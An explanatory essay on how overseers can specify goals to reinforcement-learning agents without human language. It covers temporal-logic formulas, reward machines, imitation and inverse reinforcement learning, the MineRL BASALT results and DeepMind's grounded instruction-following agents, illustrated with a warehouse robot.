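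The agent trained on about 700,000 games and then played games it had never seen. It earned some reward in every evaluation level that a person could solve, and performed well at hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which were not in its training. Earning some reward is a low bar, since the goal only has to be true for a moment. The agent's behaviour when unsure is more informative, because it experimented with the objects until it recognised that the goal held. Around 30 minutes of extra training on a new game greatly improved its performance, while agents trained from scratch often failed completely.

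AdA, the successor that DeepMind presented in 2023, worked in a larger version of XLand where two objects could turn into something else when they touched, sometimes by rules that the agent couldn't see. It discovered the rules by experimenting over a few attempts, about as quickly as human players. AdA was much better than its predecessor at finding out how an unfamiliar world works, but its goals were still relations between objects, so overseers could ask for little more than before.

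Many ordinary instructions fall outside such a vocabulary. "The crates on today's order" depends on a relation between a crate and a document, and "somewhere out of people's way" depends on where people are likely to walk. To add either relation, someone would have to write a program that checks whether it holds. That is easy for "near" in a simulator, which tracks the position of every object, but much harder with a camera in a real building. The agent would then have to train on games that use the new relation, because it can't interpret a symbol it has never encountered. Goals in ordinary words raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

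XLand's goals also can't make a robot keep the fire door clear during the job. If the goal is "six crates on the dock and no crate near the fire door", it is false until the sixth crate arrives, so the reward is zero whether or not the door is clear. The robot can therefore stack crates against the door while it works without losing any reward, provided it clears them away by the end.

### Rules about the whole run

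Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about an entire sequence of events. Computer scientists have used it since the 1970s. It combines "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) with a few words about time, including F for "eventually", G for "always" and U for "until". The warehouse job might become

G ¬blocked ∧ F (loaded ∧ F parked)

In words, the fire door is never blocked, and at some point six crates are on the dock, after which the robot parks in its charging bay. The formula includes the "never" and the "before" that the photograph couldn't show. A formula can also express "keep doing", since G F means that something happens again and again without end.

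An agent that sees only the current state can't tell whether it has already loaded the dock, so software translates the formula into an automaton, a small diagram of stages that tracks progress. The automaton stays in the first stage until six crates are loaded and in the second until the robot parks, then moves to a finished stage. If the door is blocked at any stage, the automaton moves permanently to a failed stage. The agent receives the current stage along with its camera view.

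A reward machine, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced, is an automaton of this sort with rewards attached to the moves between stages. Here it might give one point for loading the dock and one for parking afterwards. The automaton also supplies the memory that the one-way traffic rule in the previous section required. It records which direction the robot chose first, so overseers don't have to work out what the state should include.

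Until recently, most agents of this type trained on one formula at a time. In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) trained agents that can follow formulas they have never seen. During training, the agent practises random sequences of things to reach and things to avoid. It earns +1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching something forbidden, which also ends the run. Given a new formula, the system builds the automaton, lists the sequences that would satisfy the formula, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. For example, if the agent may go to either a green or a yellow area but must never enter a blue one, it can choose yellow because the route there stays further from blue.

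The researchers tested 16 complicated formulas in three simple simulated worlds, one of them a seven-by-seven grid of letters. The new agents' average success rates were between 86% and 100%, depending on the formula. Two earlier methods did well on some formulas but badly on others, with success rates as low as 7% for one method and 0% for the other. The new agents could also handle tasks that never end, such as going back and forth between two areas while avoiding a third.

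These results are encouraging for overseers of an agent without language, because a formula can state a constraint exactly and needs no English. But even if the overseer specifies that the agent must never enter an area, training only penalizes entering it. With +1 for finishing and −1 for a violation, a route with a small risk of entering the forbidden area can be the best choice if it makes finishing much more likely. Jackermeier and Abate also chose to reward speed, and they accept that this may slightly lower the chance of satisfying the formula.

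The formula also depends on a way to detect when "blocked" is true. Jackermeier and Abate assume a labelling function that gives, for every state, the basic statements that hold. This is trivial in a world of coloured areas, but in the warehouse somebody has to build a detector and decide whether a trolley half a metre from the door counts as blocking it. If the detector misses pallets two metres away, the robot can satisfy the formula even when nobody can get out.

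Even with a perfect detector, an agent can't reliably learn to satisfy every formula. Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved that learning can be guaranteed only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether the formula is true. For any other formula, without more knowledge of the environment, no algorithm can guarantee that a number of trials set in advance will probably produce a policy close to the best possible.

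Suppose each time the robot drives past the fire door, there is a one-in-a-million chance that a crate slides off and blocks it. A thousand practice runs would almost certainly show nothing wrong. But a robot that uses this route forever will sooner or later block the door, so the route violates "never". No amount of practice removes the problem, because the true chance could always be too small for that amount to reveal. The rule "never during this eight-hour shift" does come with a guarantee, because the robot has either kept it or broken it by the end of the shift, but the overseers would have to set it again every morning.

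## What do demonstrations tell the agent, and what do they leave open?

An overseer who can't define exactly when a fire door counts as blocked can still drive the robot through a shift and keep the door clear. The agent can use a recording of her shift to copy what she did, or to try to infer her goal and pursue it in its own way.

### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning treats the recording as a list of situations s, each paired with the action a that the demonstrator took. Training adjusts the policy π to make those actions as probable as possible, by maximizing the sum of log π(a | s) over all the recorded pairs. This requires no reward and no practice by the agent.

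Copying goes wrong once the agent leaves the situations in the recording. A cloned robot might turn slightly late and end up at an angle to the shelf. If the overseer never approached a shelf at that angle, the robot has nothing to copy and has to guess, and a bad guess takes it further from anything she did. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, saw this kind of drift in several Minecraft agents trained on human players' actions. Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, found in early experiments that cloned agents often did much worse than the demonstrations.

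Very skilled demonstrations can make the problem worse. Ryu and colleagues note that ordinary human play includes mistakes and recoveries, whereas the expert programs they used as demonstrators for robotics tasks and Atari games rarely got into trouble. They had to add recordings of the experts recovering from positions the learning agent had got into. Warehouse overseers would also benefit from recording someone dropping a crate and picking it up.

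### Inferring the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list several reasons to do this extra work instead of copying the behaviour. A reward usually describes a task more briefly and robustly than a policy does. The agent can use the reward in a new building, where the demonstrator's exact movements would be useless, and may carry out the task better than she did.

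The method needs some assumption about how people's goals lead to their actions. Assuming that people always act perfectly would make a single fumble impossible to explain. The usual model is therefore a noisily rational demonstrator, who chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. In the version that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) use in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, the probability that she takes action a in state s is

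P(a | s) = exp(β A(s, a)) / Σ exp(β A(s, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ open to her. The advantage of an action, A(s, a), is zero for the best action. For any other action it is negative, and its size is the future reward she loses by taking that action. β measures how reliably she chooses well. When β is zero she acts at random, and when it is very high she almost always takes the best action.

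Suppose a yellow line on the warehouse floor leads from the shelves to the dock. The robot is considering two explanations of the overseer's driving, "reach the dock" and "follow the yellow line", and gives each a 50% chance. She then makes fifty trips along the line to the dock. Both explanations predict every trip equally well, so both stay at 50%, and more trips along the line wouldn't change that.

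Then someone repaints the line so that it turns off to the packing bench. The overseer leaves the line at the fork and drives to the dock. Suppose a wrong turn loses 2.2 points under either explanation, and β is 1. Since exp(2.2) is about 9, a driver who wants to reach the dock turns toward it 90% of the time, and a driver who wants to follow the line turns toward the dock 10% of the time. The trip is nine times as likely under "reach the dock", so the robot's belief in that explanation rises to 90%. A second such trip would raise it to almost 99%.

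The robot learned more from one trip in the right circumstances than from fifty in the wrong ones, but how much it learned depends on β. If it assumed a less careful driver, with β at 0.5, the same trip would be only three times as likely under the dock explanation and would raise the robot's belief in the dock to 75%. The calculation also compares only the explanations on the robot's list, so if the overseer was actually heading for wherever the lorry had parked, the robot would still become 90% sure of the dock.

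Demonstrations can also convey things that nobody thought to specify. If the overseer takes a long detour to avoid leaving crates by the fire door, the formula makes that detour improbable unless something about the door matters to her. The reward of one point per crate didn't include this information. But as with inverse reward design, the agent gets no evidence about the door if the door was never in the way during the demonstrations.

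### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, when it was already apparent that demonstrations don't determine a single reward. A reward of zero for every outcome makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the first methods dealt with this by choosing the reward under which the demonstrated policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward is the demonstrator's actual goal.

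Skalse and colleagues studied how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. Some of it is harmless. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount. If Φ is 5 in the aisle nearest the dock and 0 elsewhere, the robot gains almost 5 points on entering that aisle and loses 5 on leaving it. Over a whole run, the discounted extra terms cancel out except for −Φ at the starting point, which is the same for every route. The two rewards therefore have the same best policies in every building, and it doesn't matter which of them the agent learns.

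Other ambiguities are harmless until the environment changes. The demonstrator's formula depends on the average reward that an action brings, so she would act the same way if reward moved from one possible result to another without changing the average. Consider a conveyor that delivers half its crates upright and half on their sides, straight onto a lorry. Ten points for an upright crate and none for a tipped one averages five points, and so does the reverse. Nobody could tell from watching her use this conveyor which result she prefers. But a new conveyor that tips every crate would earn no points under the first reward and ten per crate under the second, so whether the agent should use it depends on which reward is right. Demonstrations also leave open the reward for events that can't happen where she gives them. If crates never fall in the simulator, nothing she does there shows how bad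 a fallen crate would be.

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is a problem only if the rewards that fit the data would lead to different results in use. It may therefore be harmless in a robot that never leaves the building where it learned, but it is a greater risk in a general agent, which is meant to work in unfamiliar settings. Demonstrations in varied environments help. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh that optimal behaviour across a class of environments covering all possible dynamics would remove this kind of ambiguity. But overseers can't stage every possible environment, and they don't behave optimally.

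### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

The noisily rational model treats mistakes as random slips, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. An overseer might wrongly believe that aisle 3 is closed and take the longer way round every morning. Suppose her detour is nine times as likely if she dislikes aisle 3 as if she only wants to reach the dock. After three mornings, an agent that started with even odds would put them at 729 to 1 in favour of a dislike that she doesn't have, and each further detour would make it more confident in that error.

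Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a better method could separate people's goals from their mistakes without being told how people err. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward she is trying to obtain and the planner p is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, including all her biases. The agent observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Even if it knows this policy perfectly, all of the following fit an overseer who drives crates to the dock:

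- She wants crates on the dock and plans reasonably well.
- She wants to keep crates off the dock and plans so badly that she always does the opposite of what would help.
- She has no goal and simply drives this way.
- Her reward is a point for each movement she happens to make, and she never looks beyond the next one.

More recordings can't rule out any of these explanations, because they all predict the same driving. Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when several theories fit the data, doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The last two explanations need little more than a description of the driving, so they are simpler than the sensible one, which has to describe real goals and real biases. The explanation with reversed goals is about as simple as the sensible one. Armstrong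 and Mindermann call this argument semi-formal because it depends on the choice of programming language. They also show that without any assumption about the planner, whatever the agent does could turn out to be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

The agent therefore needs what the researchers call normative assumptions, which designers have to build in because no observation can supply them. One is noisy rationality, which the researchers acknowledge works well on many well-specified problems. Other methods assume a particular bias, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate its strength together with the person's goals. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to demonstrators who don't discount the future at a constant rate.

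The agent could also learn the planner from examples where it already knows the goal. The warehouse overseers could record themselves driving to a marked spot, so the robot sees what mistakes they typically make. This assumes they make similar mistakes on other jobs.

People infer each other's goals from behaviour every day, and they often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share normative assumptions. A language model's training text will include many judgements about what counts as a mistake, but an agent without language starts with only the assumptions its designers gave it.

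### Minecraft tasks without a reward function

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 tested how much demonstrations and other human feedback can convey to an agent in Minecraft, a video game about digging, crafting and building in a world made of blocks. According to *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the organisers picked four tasks for which they expected a reward function to be hard to write. The tasks were to find a cave, to build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, to pen a pair of animals beside a village house, and to build a new house in the style of the village. The last two also included an instruction not to harm the village.

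The agents saw the screen and acted through the keyboard and mouse. The competitors read the task descriptions in English, but their agents didn't have to, because each team could submit a separate agent for each task. Human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and decided which had done better. The organisers turned these choices into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results.

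*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the first year, the winning team wrote much of its agent's behaviour by hand. The team also trained the agent to copy how players navigated, and trained a network on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise things like caves and water. The second-placed team used only demonstrations, with a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and its agent was the best at finding caves. But even the top agents found caves much less often than people do, and no team made much progress on building a house.

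The 2022 competitors had over 600 hours of demonstrations. They could also start from VPT, an OpenAI model that had learned from video how to move around in Minecraft. The average ratings below come from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

| Entrant | How it worked | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert players | Human play | 2.43 and 2.17 |
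| GoUp (first place) | Hand-written scripts with learned detectors | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | Found the most similar recorded moment and copied its actions | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | Behavioural cloning from VPT | −0.32 |
| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

The cloned agent was closer to random play than to either person. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes part of the agent's trouble to its short memory of recent observations, which made long-term planning harder. GoUp's lead came mostly from the waterfall and the house. For the house, its team had programmed the steps for building pillars, walls and doors, so the agent didn't have to learn them from demonstrations.

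The judges also compared the agents on particular qualities. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that GoUp came closer to people in how often it made a waterfall, but did poorly on everything else, including the choice of location and the quality of the picture. It met the requirement that a program can easily check, making a waterfall, but not the requirements that the result be "beautiful" or "scenic".

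The best results for a learned agent since then come from Mirror, which Ryu and colleagues presented in October 2026. One network takes the game's video as input and predicts the next 1.6 seconds as a skilled player would continue it. Another predicts which keys and mouse movements would make the screen change that way. Its predictions are mostly wrong at first, but each attempt still provides a correct example of which actions led to which change on the screen. Mirror therefore needs neither a reward nor a record of the keys that people pressed.

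After five hours of play, it found a cave in 82% of trials, compared with 95% for people, and made a waterfall in 36%, compared with 100%. Training on recorded key presses raised these rates to 91% and 45%. Mirror and all the other learned agents scored zero on the animal pen and the house. GoUp's old script built the house 91% of the time.

These figures come from only 11 worlds per task, so 36% means four waterfalls. The researchers also replaced the human judges with objective tests, which counted a waterfall if the agent had placed the water and was facing it at the end. The results therefore show much better execution, but not whether the agent learned what makes a waterfall beautiful. Mirror also isn't strictly language-free. It received no text instructions for these tasks, but its video network began as a model with a text component.

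Longer jobs still need more help from people. Obtaining a diamond can take up to an hour of play, and Ryu and colleagues had to write a program to choose which of 16 sub-goals the video network should pursue next. With this program and recorded key presses, their agent obtained a diamond in 5.5% of attempts. The previous best result for this kind of agent, from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), was 0.7%.

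### Different bodies

The Minecraft agents had the same controls as the people they learned from, but a warehouse robot might have to learn from someone who carries crates by hand. The robot can reach higher shelves than she can, but it can't fit through some of the gaps she uses. Behavioural cloning can't directly use a recording of her, because the robot has no action that corresponds to gripping a crate with two hands.

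Mirror's approach is more promising here because it learns what a scene should look like separately from which actions produce it, and it doesn't have to copy pointless actions. In the Atari games Assault and Zaxxon, Ryu and colleagues' agent followed the predicted screens of an expert program and outscored the expert by 10% and 25%. The expert kept pressing the fire button when this had no effect, but the agent didn't need to copy those presses because they didn't change the screen.

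For the same reason, video leaves out actions that matter but can't be seen. For example, the recordings didn't show BASALT players pressing Escape to end an attempt, so the researchers trained the video network to predict a grey screen at that point. A video of the warehouse wouldn't show how hard the overseer gripped a fragile crate.

Demonstrations are also harder to interpret when the demonstrator's body differs from the agent's. If the overseer never puts crates on the top shelf, she may have a reason to keep it empty, or she may be too short to reach it. Jeon and colleagues, whose framework Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, model a demonstration as a choice from a set of options. To infer her reward correctly, a robot should include only the options she had. If she is too short and the robot assumes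 she can reach everything it can, it will wrongly infer that she wants the shelf empty.

### Jobs that nobody can demonstrate

People can't demonstrate a job they can't do, but they can sometimes build up to it. Rahtz and colleagues tried this with Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft that is very hard to control.

1. A person looked through videos of random flight and labelled frames in which the craft was level and slow. A network learned to recognise this state, which took roughly 400 labelled frames, and its output served as the reward for a "stabilise" policy.
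2. The same method produced policies for flying steadily left, flying steadily right, and dropping with the engines off.
3. The person then demonstrated landings by watching short previews of what each policy would do next and choosing the best one, over and over.

Defining the four policies took about an hour. Eight demonstrated landings, which took another 15 minutes, were enough to train an agent that landed successfully more than 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the person's own demonstrations. Training also used the comparisons between each preview the person chose and the ones they rejected.

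This method requires people to recognise a good next step rather than operate the controls skilfully, and they can't always do that. Someone choosing among previews of AlphaGo's possible moves would probably have rejected move 37. No one could demonstrate how to coordinate hundreds of robots at once, and someone watching previews might not know which was best. An agent could infer a reward from demonstrations of smaller jobs and apply it to the large one, but it would then face situations that no demonstration covered, where rewards that fit the demonstrator's behaviour may imply different actions.

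### Demonstrating in order to teach

An overseer who is just doing her job follows the yellow line because it goes where she is going. If she wanted to teach the robot that the line doesn't matter, she might leave it on purpose, and that one trip could provide evidence that fifty ordinary trips did not.

In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Mark Ho and colleagues studied how showing someone a task differs from just doing it. In their model, a teacher favours demonstrations that make an observer more confident of the true goal. In two experiments, people who were showing a task changed their behaviour in the ways the model predicted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms also learned better from these demonstrations, even though the algorithms treated them as ordinary behaviour.

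An agent that knows it is being taught could learn more, because it could consider why the teacher chose this demonstration and not an easier one. Assistance games, which model the person and the agent as partners pursuing a goal that only the person knows, allow for this reasoning. Without it, a demonstration could teach the wrong behavior. For example, an overseer might drive up to the fire door and turn away sharply to draw attention to it, and a robot that mistook this for normal work might start visiting the door on every trip.

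Teaching also depends on what the overseer thinks the robot might misunderstand. She will leave the yellow line on purpose only if she thinks the robot may be following it.

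## Can an agent learn to follow instructions without having read human text?

Leaving the yellow line on purpose is an indirect way to tell a robot that the dock is what matters, and a word for "dock" would be quicker if the robot could learn one. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers at DeepMind trained a series of agents to follow instructions in simulated rooms, and most of these agents learned words only in those rooms. Developers have since built the leading instruction-following agents on language models and largely moved on from this approach, but the earlier work still gives a good idea of how much overseers could tell an agent that has never read human text.

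### Tying words to objects

In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues trained an agent that saw small first-person images of simulated rooms and received a written instruction. The words initially meant nothing to it. If the instruction was "pick the pink striped ladder", the rooms might contain that ladder, a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush. The agent received a positive reward for picking the right object and a negative reward for picking any other.

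The agent learns much of what an instruction means from the wrong objects it could choose. If it were told to find a striped pink ladder and no plain pink ladder ever appeared, it could ignore "striped" and still earn every point.

In the simplest version, the room held two objects and the instruction was a single word that fitted only one of them. The researchers used 59 words for shapes, colours and patterns, and for comparisons such as "larger" and "darker". Reward alone taught the agent nothing, even after millions of attempts. It came too rarely, and the agent made no use of everything it saw in between. Hermann and colleagues therefore gave it extra tasks to learn from along the way:

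- predict the next image from the current image and its own action
- predict the words of the instruction from the image
- predict the coming reward
- practise its value estimates again on stored experience

The agent learned fastest with all four. The second task could also help overseers, because a trained agent outputs the words that best fit what it is looking at. If the warehouse robot output "crate" while facing a rubbish bin, overseers would know about the mistake before it delivered the bin. But the words describe only what the robot sees, not what it is about to do.

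The agent needed thousands of attempts to learn its first words, partly because it was also learning to see and move. An agent that already knew two words learned 20 new ones faster than an untrained agent did, and it learned faster still as its vocabulary grew.

Harder instructions needed a curriculum, a planned series of lessons. To learn to fetch an object from a room with a particular floor colour, the agent went through four lessons, each with a more complex layout or a wider choice of objects and words. Only agents that had solved one lesson could solve the next. Someone teaching an agent with no human language would therefore have to work out the order of the lessons as well as the rewards.

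The agent could also follow instructions it had not received in training. Hermann and colleagues trained it on about 90% of the possible colour and shape pairs, and it understood the remaining pairs too, even if it had never received a colour or shape word on its own. After learning "larger" and "smaller" with some shapes, it applied them almost perfectly to others. It applied "lighter" and "darker" less well to new colours.

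### Using known words in new ways

Overseers can't train an agent on every instruction in advance, so it matters when the agent can follow instructions it hasn't practised. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, trained an agent to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When they told it to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time. It was also over 90% accurate at putting objects on a bed or a tray when it had only practised lifting those objects. The movements were easier than in real life, since lifting hardly depended on an object's shape.

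"Not" was much harder to learn. The researchers put two objects in a room and told the agent to find something that was "not a box", which meant going to the other object. They trained it on "not" with some words and tested it with others, where guessing would be right half the time. After training with six words, the agent was right only 40% of the time, so it went to the named object more often than to the correct one. Accuracy rose to 60% with 40 training words and 78% with 100. The researchers suspect that the agent with little training treated each phrase as a separate name, so that "not a box" referred to the particular objects that had been correct in training. An overseer who taught "not" with a few kinds of crate and then said "not the fire door" could send the robot to the fire door.

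The kind of world the agents trained in mattered, as well as the number of words. In a simplified version of the putting task, agents trained in a 3D room got 63% of the new instructions right, while agents that saw a flat grid from above got 40%. Centring the grid view on the agent raised the score to 60%. In another test, an agent that could walk around two objects identified every new combination of colour and shape, while a similar network that saw only a still picture identified 80%.

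These results are encouraging for an agent that learned its skills by acting. Hill and colleagues also compared agents with and without instructions on a task of collecting matching objects. After adjusting for the initial guess that agents without instructions had to make, they found that both kinds handled new combinations about equally well, relative to their training performance. They took this as a sign, though not proof, that language wasn't the main cause of the generalisation.

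### Learning a name from one introduction

A warehouse receives new equipment all the time, and overseers would like to name each item once rather than thousands of times. In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to learn invented names for objects after being given each name once.

1. The agent explores a room with three objects. When it looks at one, it receives a sentence such as "This is a dax."
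2. The simulator moves the objects around and sends an instruction, such as "Pick up a dax."
3. The agent earns a full point if the first object it lifts is the dax. It also earns a tenth of a point for visiting each object in the first stage.
4. In the next episode, the simulator gives out new names at random, so remembering the old ones is no help.

The agent could do well only by learning a general way to pick up names. With a standard memory network, it did no better than guessing, which is right a third of the time. With a memory that stores what it sees next to the words it received at that moment, and with added training to reconstruct its observations, it was right 98% of the time after a billion steps. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, did equally well when it was also trained to reconstruct its observations.

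After training with 20 objects, the agent did almost as well with objects it had never seen. It could also combine a new name with words it had learned slowly, as in "put the dax in the box". But when it learned a name from one object and then had to pick up a different object of the same kind, it was right only 55% of the time. Training on that specific skill raised the figure to 88%. An overseer who taught the robot the name of one gas cylinder therefore couldn't count on it to recognise a different model of cylinder.

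Each name also lasted for only one episode. Hill and colleagues left making such knowledge permanent to later research. Until someone solved that problem, the overseers would have to introduce the gas cylinder again at the start of every run.

### Learning from people's conversations

In these experiments, programs wrote the instructions and checked the results. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, used people for both jobs in the Playroom, a simulated room with toys and furniture. One person was given a prompt, such as asking the other player to bring something, then looked around and typed an instruction for the other person to carry out. The recordings contained 610,608 episodes, roughly two years of interaction, and 320,144 different instructions.

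People could give instructions whose completion would be hard to check with code. In one episode, a player asked for "the object next to the magenta table", apparently meaning a red toy aeroplane. The other player lifted a blue keyboard that was also next to the table, and this counted as a success.

The agent learned about 550 words from these sessions. People had typed every instruction, so it was not strictly free of human text, but it encountered each sentence together with the room the sentence was about. The researchers began with imitation because an untrained agent almost never succeeds, so a human judge has little to reward.

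An agent trained only to copy the recorded actions succeeded 20% of the time. Extra training that linked words to what was in view raised the rate to 37%. The rate rose to 47% when the agent was also rewarded for behaviour that a second network couldn't distinguish from a person's, while another copy of the agent gave the instructions. Replaying recordings of human instructors in some of these practice sessions raised it to 57%. When people gave instructions live, the best agent succeeded 59% of the time. Judges rated people successful more than 90% of the time.

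The agent could also combine familiar words in new ways. The researchers removed the roughly 23,000 training episodes that contained an orange duck, but kept episodes with other orange objects or ducks of other colors. The agent then handled orange ducks almost as well as an agent trained on all the episodes.

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, extended the work to the Playhouse, which has several rooms. They recorded nearly three years of play with 778,808 different instructions. People judged the new agent, MIA, successful in over 70% of their live interactions with it, about three-quarters of the rate people achieved in the same role. The paper's abstract describes this as success 75% of the time. The people interacting with MIA weren't trying to make it fail. MIA was good at going to objects and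 lifting them, and worse at placing and counting them. It also sometimes asked for clarification, which would be useful to overseers even in simple words.

But MIA couldn't follow an instruction that depended on an unfamiliar noun or verb. To learn about a new object, a drum, it needed up to 12 hours of recordings of people interacting with one. To learn the verb "clear", meaning to take everything off a table or shelf, it needed about one hour. That is quick compared with the original training, but an overseer has to find people to act out each new word. Abramson and colleagues left training from people's judgements to later work.

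### Where human text came in

An agent that has learned a fixed command such as "put the picture frame on the bed" may not understand "pop that photo on the bed for me". *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020) tackled this by giving the agent a component from BERT, a language model trained on text. The agent practised only commands that a program had generated from templates. Without further training, it then did substantially better than chance on instructions that people had written in their own words.

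BERT already represented words and phrases with similar uses in similar ways, so a new wording could reach the rest of the agent in a form close to one it had practised. A language-free agent would have to learn each new wording in its own environment. Performance above chance also falls well short of what overseers need from a robot that works near people.

Text can also influence an agent through the training of its visual components. SIMA 1, which DeepMind presented in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), followed hundreds of basic instructions in a range of 3D games, using only the screen, keyboard and mouse. It started with visual components already trained on other data. When such training matches pictures with captions, the components learn distinctions that people draw in writing, even if the agent never receives the captions.

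According to *SIMA 2* (2025), agents trained from scratch mostly failed outside the settings where they had learned. Researchers therefore added pretrained vision, then pretrained representations of words and sentences, and finally built whole agents from models trained on internet data. SIMA 1 was still limited to short, direct instructions, couldn't reply, and often failed in new situations. DeepMind built SIMA 2 on the Gemini language model.

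This history is less encouraging than the orange duck example. The experiments in the Playroom and similar rooms mostly tested new combinations of familiar words and objects in a familiar kind of place, whereas a general agent would often be in unfamiliar places. The agents were small by today's standards (MIA had only 57 million parameters), so a much larger one might do better. In the 2020 Playroom experiments, however, each doubling of the data improved performance by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size would require doubling the hours of human play again.

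### What a word learned by acting can mean

In Hill and colleagues' 2019 experiments, the agent counted as having "lifted" an object if it raised the object more than half a metre for two seconds. In training, "lift" meant only passing that test. A word learned from reward can cover only distinctions that affected the reward.

The word "crate" is easy to teach this way. The overseers can fill the simulated warehouse with crates, bins, pallets and trolleys, and reward the robot for fetching the right one. They may need many examples, but they can check every time whether the robot fetched the right object.

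The word "irreversible" is much harder to teach, because no mistake has a lasting effect in a simulator that resets after each attempt. The overseers could include vases that stay broken until the end of a run, and reward the robot for avoiding actions they had labelled "irreversible", but it might then learn that the word means breaking a vase. That would do little to stop it from wiping the only copy of the stock records, which leaves no visible damage.

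Whether someone has consented depends on what they understood and whether they were free to refuse. In the warehouse, the overseers could reward the robot for moving a colleague's trolley only after he presses a green button, which would teach it to wait for the button. If he pressed it by mistake, or because the robot had pinned him against a shelf, the training would give the robot no reason to treat that press differently.

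Learning from people could go further, because nobody has to write a test for each word. People could record themselves asking before they move each other's belongings, with the owner sometimes refusing. An agent like MIA might learn a lot from these recordings about when to ask and how to respond. But it would have only the cases people thought to act out, and two cases might look the same on screen even though only one involved real agreement.

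People also learn words from other words. Someone who knows "undo" can learn "irreversible" by being told that it describes something nobody can undo. An agent with enough grounded words might be able to do the same, which would remove much of the difficulty. None of these experiments tested whether an agent could learn a word from a definition. The closest was "This is a dax", which names an object already in view.

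### Instructions and descriptions

Even with a limited vocabulary, overseers can choose whether to tell the robot what to do or to describe what matters and let it decide. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) worked out when each approach is better.

In their model, a listener chooses one of three mushrooms at a time, and a speaker knows what each kind is worth. An instruction names a mushroom to take. If that kind isn't available at a later choice, the listener picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, for example that blue is worth −2. The speaker's aim is to give the listener the highest average reward over H choices:

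U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

U_present is the expected reward from the next choice, and U_future is the average expected reward from later choices. H therefore measures how long the listener will act without further advice.

Suppose the instruction "take the left aisle" is worth 2 points on the warehouse robot's next choice and nothing on average after that, while the description "wet floors are bad" is worth 1 point on every choice. If the overseer speaks again after each choice, H is 1, and the instruction is worth 2 points to the description's 1. The two are equally good when H is 2. If the robot makes ten choices before the overseer speaks again, H is 10, and the instruction averages only 0.2 points per choice while the description averages 1.

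Simulations showed the same pattern. When the listener had only one choice to make, the best speaker concentrated on the mushrooms in front of the listener. When many choices lay ahead, it described the value of green, which made no difference to the first choice but mattered most later. Sumers and colleagues also designed a listener that infers what the speaker probably values from her words, much as inverse reward design infers the intended reward from a written one. In an experiment with human speakers, this listener recovered the values they were trying to convey.

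Descriptions can also refer to things the listener has never encountered. A speaker can warn about a poisonous mushroom before anyone finds one. Overseers would like to use descriptions this way for the fire door, because the simulated warehouse never has a fire.

But Sumers and colleagues assume that the speaker and listener already agree on what the words mean. "Blocked exits are very bad" is useful only if the robot has learned "blocked" and "exit" from examples broad enough to cover the exits in the next building. The overseers of a language-free agent can therefore give useful instructions early on, while they are nearby. When it later works alone and they need descriptions, they may not have been able to teach it many of the words they want to use.

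### Languages that agents invent

Suppose two warehouse robots invent their own signals. One can see which of two aisles is free and sends a high or low tone to the other, which then chooses an aisle. Both earn a point if the second robot chooses the free aisle. The high tone could mean "left" or "right", and either code earns the same reward. Which code the robots adopt may depend on chance events early in training.

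The tones also need to distinguish between situations only when the task rewards it. If a pallet and an injured person both make an aisle impassable, one tone can cover both. Overseers who had heard that tone a hundred times, always with a pallet in the aisle, might decide that it meant "pallet", and would then mistake an injured person for a pallet.

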